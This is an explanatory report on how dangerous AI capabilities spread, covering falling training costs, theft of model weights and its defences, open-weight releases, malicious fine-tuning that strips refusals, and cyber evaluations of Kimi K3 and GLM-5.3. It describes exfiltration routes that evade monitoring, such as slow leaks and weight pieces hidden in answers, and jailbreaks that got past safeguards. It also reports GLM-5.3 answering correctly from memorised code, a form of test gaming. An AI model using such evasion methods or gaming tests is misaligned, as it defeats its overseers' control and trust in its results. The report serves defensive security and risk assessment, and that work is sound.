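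The result is very sensitive to k, which they could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models, of four models each. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of about 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and about 20-fold. Across the families, the possible gain ranged from none to 50-fold.

Scher used a simpler method. For each level of ability, he identified each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and measured how quickly the compute required fell between 2023 and 2025. The rates for different levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. The 60-fold figure is an average using weights he chose. A critic suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute were inflating the result. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median hardly changed. His overall estimate is 20-fold,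 with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Much of the difference comes from what the analysts were trying to measure. Ho and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of better methods, so they excluded models they believed were distilled, while Scher kept them because he wanted to know how quickly others catch up. His approach is closer to the situation of someone looking for a shortcut, who would use any help available. But it counts some of the savings from distillation as progress in methods, so adding the benefits of distillation to his rate would count those savings twice.

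Testing may also make progress look faster than it is. Some of the gains in newer models' scores may come from training aimed at popular tests, or from test questions that leaked into the training data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can also score well with less training because they use more compute for each answer.

Data is also scarce, because developers often keep their training compute secret and few publish how much post-training uses. The 2024 estimate assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue, and Epoch AI reports a criticism that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho gives his tenfold estimate an 80% interval of 2 to 50 and says that it might change from day to day. Rapid progress is at least plausible, since Scher found that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models outperformed a leading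 model of the previous generation about seven and a half months later, with roughly a tenth of the compute.

Threefold is probably too low for a developer who can use modern post-training, and the 60-fold figure depends heavily on a few models and on Scher's choice of weights. A range of threefold to tenfold seems reasonable for planning, but it means the example run could cost from $1 million to $11 million after two years.

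### What know-how does not supply

These calculations cover only the compute for a successful run. Suppose a project spends $100 million on that run and another $100 million on data and staff. After two years of threefold annual gains, the run costs about $11 million, but the project still costs $111 million if the other costs stay the same. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

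The developer also needs access to enough chips, whatever the price, and engineers who can keep a large run working. Minor settings can decide whether the run succeeds. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers trained with an older technique were nearly impossible to scale beyond a certain setting, although other researchers have made the technique work almost as well as the modern one. A developer working from a stolen description that leaves out such details could spend months on failed runs.

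Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so developers have to run expensive tests at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, which found that the biggest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A thief who learns which ideas passed, and already has the chips to train large models, avoids much of this cost. A leak is therefore most useful to a rival company or a well-equipped state.

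### How much is already public

Published research supplied most of the measured gains in pretraining efficiency up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods, then extrapolated to the size of leading models in 2023. They estimated that efficiency had improved about 3,360-fold since 2012, and that two published advances, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, accounted for about 1,300-fold of this. Chinchilla scaling is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100, the two advances supplied 88% of the gain.

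The largest models in these experiments had about 29 million weights, and the estimate extrapolates the results to runs around 100,000 times larger. The study also did not test improvements in data or post-training. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold, which would leave a factor of about 17 to come from advances other than the two main ones. Some of those are also public, including designs that use only part of the network for each piece of text.

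But rivals already know the published methods, so what they gain from a leak depends on how far the developer's methods are ahead of the best public ones. If secret methods make a developer's training five times more efficient, a rival without them must spend $500 million to match a $100 million run. Nobody outside the companies can measure that lead today, because the experiments only cover methods up to 2023 and recent work on data and reinforcement learning is less visible. Published research gives a newcomer most of what the field has learned, but perhaps not enough to match the leaders at a similar cost.

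Small developers may also gain less from the same publications. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and estimated total gains of only about 20-fold for very small runs. If future advances follow the same pattern, the cost of a dangerous capability will fall more slowly as it comes within reach of smaller groups, and forecasts that assume a constant yearly rate of decline will underestimate the cost in later years.

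## Theft of model weights

Stealing the weights is the most complete way to get a private model's capabilities, because the file already contains the results of the research, data work, pretraining and post-training. Someone who learns only the developer's methods still has to pay for a training run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two earlier frontier models. A thief who took either model's weights would have avoided that cost and the wait for training.

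### What the thief gains

Theft also frees the user from the provider's filters and monitoring. A thief who runs the model elsewhere can ask as many harmful questions as the hardware allows, and the provider cannot cut off access. This matters most for projects that need long and repeated help. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced stronger security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the full report, Anthropic explains that it protects weights because a thief would have such persistent, unrestricted access. The thief can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or add specialist skill.

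Some unreleased versions of a model may be more useful to a thief than the released one. During post-training, engineers can save versions that have most of the finished model's skill but have not yet learned to refuse harmful requests. Developers also test models without safeguards to find out how dangerous they could be. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anyone who stole such a version could have used it without first having to remove safeguards.

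Stealing a model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests gives a skilled thief only a small advantage, because refusals are easy to remove. The advantage is larger for someone who has chips but has never fine-tuned a model. A checkpoint saved partway through pretraining would suit a thief with a large cluster of chips, who could continue the run. If that thief stole the checkpoint four-fifths of the way through a $100 million run, finishing pretraining would cost about $20 million.

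RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public deployment, and installations at other organisations that run the model themselves. Each setting can hold its own copies, so a developer who protects only the released version leaves the weights exposed before release.

### RAND's framework

RAND's 2024 study supplied the terms that developers and standards writers now use for weight security. It sorts 38 attack methods into nine categories, which the later study of know-how also uses. Only 15 of the methods belong to the four categories that cover conventional digital security, so a company with excellent software security could still lose its weights, for example to a bribed employee. Physical access is the largest category, with seven methods that range from planting a device to a military takeover of the building.

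RAND used its feasibility scores to assign protections to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes the measures from the levels below it. Each score describes the most capable attacker in a class, and a method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. RAND generally placed the defences against a method in the security level for the least capable class of attacker for which the method scored above 1. The team then adjusted the lists with its experts.

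| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for weights | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, encryption where practical, standard commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated machines, approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying | 2 |
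| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use where available | 4 |
| SL5 | Top priorities of top states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, mathematically verified key hardware | 8 |

The layers are independent only if a failure in one does not cause another to fail. If eight layers all relied on one administrator's password, a thief who obtained it could get through all of them.

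RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. With the products then on the market, companies could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and they would probably need help from national security agencies.

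The levels are benchmarks, and RAND warns against treating them as a complete standard. A company could implement most of the measures on a list and still be exposed, because strong protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The first defense is to keep fewer copies of the weights, because an attacker needs only the least protected one. Researchers may find it convenient to keep weights on several machines, but SL2 requires keeping them off laptops and other local devices, and SL3 requires moving them to centrally managed storage. The security team is also more likely to notice unusual activity when it has fewer places to watch.

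Another safeguard is to limit who can reach copies of the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. Hardened interfaces offer a partial solution, since most employees need to use a model but not to handle the file that contains its weights. A researcher might ask the system to run a test or start a fine-tuning job and receive only the result. RAND recommends that the interface's code allow only simple operations and use as little outside software as possible, because every extra function could contain a flaw.

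For the few tasks that need direct access, the company can require approval by two people. Under Anthropic's system, an employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary permission from a second person. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one employee's account, and the attempts are independent, the chance of taking over both accounts is 0.01%. In practice, the second person might approve a plausible request without checking it, so the benefit is smaller.

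Insiders with legitimate access remain the hardest problem. Anthropic's 2025 standard covers theft by employees who have no access to the systems that process weights. It excludes theft by those who already have access or can request it, although the two-person rule should still make theft harder for them. Monitoring could help, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, quotes an acknowledgement that monitoring after the event did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

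### Limiting outgoing data

A frontier model's size helps defenders protect its weights from theft. As Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out, weights are far larger than emails or source code. If a company limits how much data can leave its servers, an attacker may be unable to copy the weights out quickly enough for them to be useful, even with complete control of the servers.

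The time needed to send a file of size S at a rate r is

t = S / r

For the imagined one-terabyte model, the results are:

| Outgoing rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years |

Limiting transfers to one megabyte a second instead of one gigabit (125 megabytes) a second makes the theft 125 times slower. The delay gives people and automatic alarms time to notice, but without monitoring it would only postpone the loss. If the security team has a 20% chance of detecting the transfer on any given day, an attacker who needs 2.2 hours would escape detection about 98% of the time, but one who needs 11.6 days would escape only about 8% of the time.

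Compression weakens the defence, because a thief who can shrink the file to a tenth of its size can transfer it in about 28 hours at one megabyte a second. That much compression may damage the model, but a thief might accept a loss of quality that paying customers would not.

A thief could also leak the file slowly to avoid setting off an alarm, but the model would lose much of its value in the meantime. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that even a fairly small model, with 70 billion weights, would take more than three years to leak at five kilobits a second. The danger is greater if the thief has many slow channels. Ten channels of 10 kilobytes a second, for instance, would reduce the 3.2 years in the table to about four months.

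Legitimate traffic is a more serious weakness. In *Defending Against Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that the servers that answer users send out roughly one terabyte a day, or about 12 megabytes a second. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a second would therefore stop most of the service. If the limit were high enough to serve customers, an attacker could steal the whole model in a day if they could replace all the answers with pieces of the model file. Hiding the pieces in 1% of the traffic would take 100 days but would be much harder to notice.

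Inference verification, a newer defence, checks whether the answers could have come from the model. A language model's output depends on its weights, the input and a series of random numbers. A separate computer that has all three can recalculate the answer and flag words that the model would have been very unlikely to produce. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, so the match is not perfect, and an attacker could hide a little data in the differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which sets out the method, estimates that it could cut the rate of undetected leakage at least a hundredfold. If a provider sends out a terabyte a day, an attacker who controlled every answer could then leak at most 10 gigabytes a day, and would need at least 100 days to extract the one-terabyte file of weights. The method would not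 catch a model that revealed its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and little trouble for legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The case for these limits has improved since then, at least for a system that sends out only text and has some form of verification. The limits protect much less if the developer also needs to move large files between sites every day.

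In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a first draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level. They would keep weights in enclaves, isolated parts of the network that each sit in a single building, and use hardware to limit the data that leaves them. A company could reduce this traffic by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer out. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, and list the problem as an open question.

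### Keeping weights encrypted in use

Encryption protects model weights while they are stored or moving between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An attacker who controls the rest of the server may then be able to read them. Confidential computing uses protected hardware to prevent this.

Thiergart and colleagues want a version in which the AI chip first uses a key installed during manufacture to prove its identity and show which software it is running. The owner then sends it encrypted weights. The chip blocks the server's main processor from its memory, decrypts the weights internally and performs the calculation. It encrypts the results before the rest of the server can access them, and the connections to other AI chips carry only encrypted data. An attacker who took over the server's operating system would find nothing readable there.

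RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as a sensible next step, although it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a protected area of the server's main processor for some confidential computing functions, so they could not protect themselves on their own. Commercial products were also not meant to resist physical attacks on the hardware. Even with perfect hardware, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

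Chip makers need years to add confidential computing features, so a developer that wants them by 2029 has to ask well before then. Confidential computing also protects the weights only on the server, and it would do little against employees who can get the system to treat their request for the weights as legitimate.

### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

Eleven of the twelve developer policies that METR compared in December 2025, all but Naver's, included measures to protect model weights. The policies differ in which attackers they cover, and a commitment to protect weights is not evidence that the protections work.

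Anthropic's 2025 standard aims to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and broad state campaigns that do not single the company out. It does not aim to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, or roughly ten other groups with state-level resources. This scope is close to that of RAND's SL3, which also covers insiders with access. The standard has more than 100 controls, and 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security when it took effect.

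Anthropic left out the strongest states because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists may indeed gain little from a model that mainly helps beginners. But this reasoning covers only the state's own use of the model. The stolen weights could also reach a less capable group if the state shared them or someone stole them again.

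Anthropic's plans have since become more ambitious, but its 2026 policy describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public aims and "not hard commitments". In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By 19 October, it had built prototype research environments with extreme security and planned to run models in isolated environments soon, but it had put less work into the matching physical protection. It had also built an inference verification prototype that checked answers from its live service. Digital signatures, introduced for the same project, had caught one rare and harmless error in its internal traffic. The company now hopes to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, but says it cannot guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers.

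Outsiders check the security of model weights, but little about these checks is public. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, auditors examined the initial design of its controls and suggested important improvements. The company also holds several security certifications and hires specialists to attack its systems. However, the report omits the auditors' findings, and a certificate for good general practice cannot establish how long the weights would stay secure under a serious attack. It would be better evidence if an independent team tried to remove a large dummy file from the company's systems and published whether the company noticed.

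Work on SL5 is still at the planning stage. The task force behind the draft standard began in March 2025 and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but being named in the document does not imply that they endorse it. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, secure chips and staff vetting.

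The proposed network has no outside connections, so it would suit a company using its best model for internal research but could not serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes a national programme to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The US government has taken a smaller step. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft NIST publication that analyses threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations.

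By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both reports describe leaks, not confirmed break-ins by a criminal group or a state. Public evidence is too weak to say whether such a break-in has since succeeded at a leading developer, because copying a file leaves the original in place and few state attacks become public.

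Access controls can fail without leading to the theft of weights. In 2026, a few contractors used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights.

### What a thief still needs

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. If each chip had 100 gigabytes of memory, the imagined model would need at least ten chips to hold its weights, and more for the working data. A training run requires far more chips. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, about 750,000 words would cost less than $5. A thief with only a few users would probably pay more per token, because the chips would often be idle.

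The thief also needs to know the network's design. RAND considers this a minor obstacle, since the thief may be able to infer the design from the structure of the weights, and it is easier to steal than the weights. Making the model work well could take longer. Engineers have to divide it among the chips, write or adapt the software that runs it, and replace the tools that the original provider had built around it. Without those tools, a model that was excellent at finding security flaws when it ran on its developer's servers might do much worse on the thief's.

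The need for secrecy also makes a stolen model harder to use. A thief who rents chips leaves payment records and depends on a cloud company that might notice the model or cooperate with the police. Buying the chips avoids the cloud company but takes more money. A state can run the model in its own data centre, and a crime syndicate could probably find enough chips and engineers. An amateur who somehow obtained the weights might have to ask others for help, and each of them could expose the theft.

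## Published weights and what fine-tuning can add

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them the same day, including amateurs who could never break into a leading developer's servers. Unlike a thief, these users have no reason to hide the file, so they can rent chips from an ordinary cloud company and ask strangers for help running the model.

### What the developer gives up

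The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve filters or withdraw the model, because people can pass copies on and run them on private systems. Honest users also have reasons to run their own copies. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a researcher can rely on a version that no provider will change or retire.

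Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, so testers who only try different prompts measure the least that a determined user could get. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) makes this point about GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute within NIST. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known wording designed to get past refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models in the comparison, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

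### Testing the model an attacker could make

A developer that tests only the version of a model it plans to release learns little about what others could turn it into. OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it and kept the altered weights private.

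The attacker they had in mind has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker couldn't build a model this capable from scratch but could do a lot of extra post-training. Few amateurs fit the description, and even a crime syndicate might not, since RAND's OC3 class, which includes such groups, has a budget of no more than $1 million for an entire operation. The team also used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, so the imagined attacker was probably more skilled than most real ones would be.

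The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, the team then used reinforcement learning on specialist problems, giving the model access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, the model worked at a command line on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. It could also browse the web, but the team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

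The team tested whether the altered model would reach OpenAI's High threshold, and whether publishing it would add to what open-weight models could already do. For the first question, they compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below High in both areas. In biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading the hosted model's safeguards. For the second, they compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

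| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory know-how, multiple choice | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
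| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated network attacks | Both at zero without hints | Not compared |

These results put the altered model below High. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

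On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, whereas the altered version exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. An evaluator who had tested only the released model would have measured its willingness to answer and learned almost nothing about its knowledge.

### Where fine-tuning helped and where it didn't

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, because the original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Training raised the score on professional challenges slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

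The model usually failed for more general reasons. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. More practice at cyber puzzles did little to correct these weaknesses, which extensive earlier training had been meant to improve. The team tried several other ways to raise the score, including letting the model choose among several next actions, but none added more than four percentage points.

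An attacker could also get more from the model by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone privately searching a copy of a program for flaws, but on a live network each failed attempt would give the defenders another chance to notice.

The altered model may have looked weaker than a real attacker's version because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try further pretraining on dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out. The team also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so those models' worst cases were probably higher than their scores. This omission exaggerates what gpt-oss added to the models already available, so the true marginal risk was probably lower than measured. It doesn't affect the question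 of whether the altered model reached the High threshold, where underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Why the answer is out of date

The finding that gpt-oss added little depended on the models available in August 2025. OpenAI was already treating one hosted system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, but every model it had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. It has since rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical. Open-weight models have also improved, and gpt-oss would probably add nothing to what today's best can do. Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in capability could accumulate across releases until a model reached High or Critical.

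The method remains useful because it identifies what limits a model. An attacker can gain a lot from fine-tuning a model soon after release if its main limits are refusals or missing tools, but may gain more by waiting for a better model if it lacks general competence. In 2025, general competence was the main limit in cybersecurity, and newer models have much more of it.

In their published work, government testers have not applied this method to the most capable open-weight models of 2026. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, and AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to draw out the models' capabilities, so its results probably understate slightly what open-weight models can do. It is therefore uncertain how much fine-tuning would add to these models' capabilities, particularly in biology, where it helped gpt-oss most.

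### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's cyber capabilities before the weights came out and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

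The first test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into the most powerful exploit it can, and its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

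None of Kimi K3's exploits gave an attacker control, despite its score of 32.2%, whereas the leading US models ran code of their choice in 20 of the 41 cases on average. But Kimi K3's score was not far below those of some US models. In CAISI's separate July tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. The comparison is approximate, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in those tests and about three points higher in the Kimi K3 assessment.

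In the second test, called The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It begins with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
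| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

The single completion raises Kimi K3's average. If the mean over all ten attempts was 17 steps, the other nine averaged only about 15. Ten attempts are also too few to establish how often the model succeeds, since one completion in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%. The result does establish that Kimi K3 can finish the whole attack. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed.

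The simulated network is much easier to attack than a well-defended company. Nobody monitors it or responds to attacks, it has no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers made sure that a path to the goal exists. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks on its own, if someone directs it to and provides the initial access. The test can't show how the model would do against active defenders. Low reliability matters less to criminals who don't care which company they hit, because with a 10% success rate against each of 100 equally exposed networks, they would expect to break into ten.

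Kimi K3 attempted both tests despite its safeguards. The testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure their full capability. An ordinary customer would get less from those models than their scores suggest, so the gap between the versions of Kimi K3 and the US models that a malicious user can reach may be smaller than the table shows.

### GLM-5.3 narrows the gap

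GLM-5.3 soon overtook Kimi K3. Z.ai launched it in August 2026 after a two-week delay for further safety tests, and on 17 September CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but other testers have also found little resistance.

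Irregular, an AI security company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent stages. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and not identical assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The same article reports that Anthropic's testers got working attacks from GLM-5.3 in 12% of attempts and from Mythos in 14%, a much smaller gap. GLM-5.3 seems to be closer to the frontier at developing an exploit for one flaw than at carrying out a long attack.

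Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws may come from memory. Irregular had planted vulnerabilities in open-source programs, which are often in models' training data, so the model could compare the altered code with the original it remembered. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model would not have this advantage with unfamiliar private software. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it does not necessarily exaggerate GLM-5.3's position relative to them.

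In another evaluation, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### How far behind open-weight models are

Analysts usually express the gap as a lag. They find the first closed model to match an open-weight model's score and count the months between the two. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put it at four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability.

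| Estimate | Open-weight models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| US government estimate in The Straits Times, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |

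CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to closed models without stating its lag in months, so the two July figures come from the release dates.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. The lag has shortened on AISI's tests, as it was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

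Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, gives GLM-5.3 a longer lag than the US government does. The two estimates may differ partly because they measure the lag to different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Barry's result as today's best open-weight model matching the top closed models of six to seven months ago. Six to seven months before October is March or April, only four or five months before GLM-5.3 came out. A lag measured to the present is shortest on the day a new open-weight model is released and grows until the next release.

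### What a lag says about danger

A lag measures time, so it can stay the same while the difference in capability grows. If the closed frontier improves by v points a month and open-weight models are L months behind, the gap in points is

gap = v × L

Epoch AI's figures, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, imply that closed models improve by about 2 points a month. If that rate doubled and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to 16 points.

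The lag also doesn't show whether either model is dangerous, since an open-weight model four months behind a harmless closed model is harmless too. Once a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold, a stable lag suggests when an open-weight model will follow, but the lag may not be stable. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. About four months after that jump, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it on Anthropic's test of exploit development.

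The lag is roughly how long an actor blocked by a provider's safeguards would have to wait for an open release. The six months used in the invented example of competing routes is within AISI's range. The real wait could be longer, since it depends on a developer choosing to publish.

Four months of warning gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But fixes take time to reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The warning therefore helps an organisation that updates its software in days more than one that takes half a year.

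None of the cyber estimates applies to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests, and CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 measure the model's willingness to answer. A lag of a few months would probably also help defenders less in biology, because vaccines and other protection against a new pathogen usually take longer to prepare than a software update.

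### The hardware

Publishing the weights does not supply the chips to run them. The memory needed for the weights alone is

M = N × b

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bytes used to store each one. Quantisation reduces b by storing the weights less precisely, usually with some loss of quality.

| Number of weights | 2 bytes each | 1 byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
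| 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The first two sizes roughly match the two gpt-oss models. A powerful consumer graphics card has 24 to 32 GB of memory, enough for the smaller model at one byte per weight. The largest models need several data-centre chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia chips of this kind, storing each weight in one byte instead of two. It then repeated two of Z.ai's own tests to check that the one-byte version performed about as well as the original.

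An attempt costs little when the model runs on a hosted service. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A hosted service could still monitor its customers, so someone who wants to avoid monitoring has to rent or buy chips to run the model.

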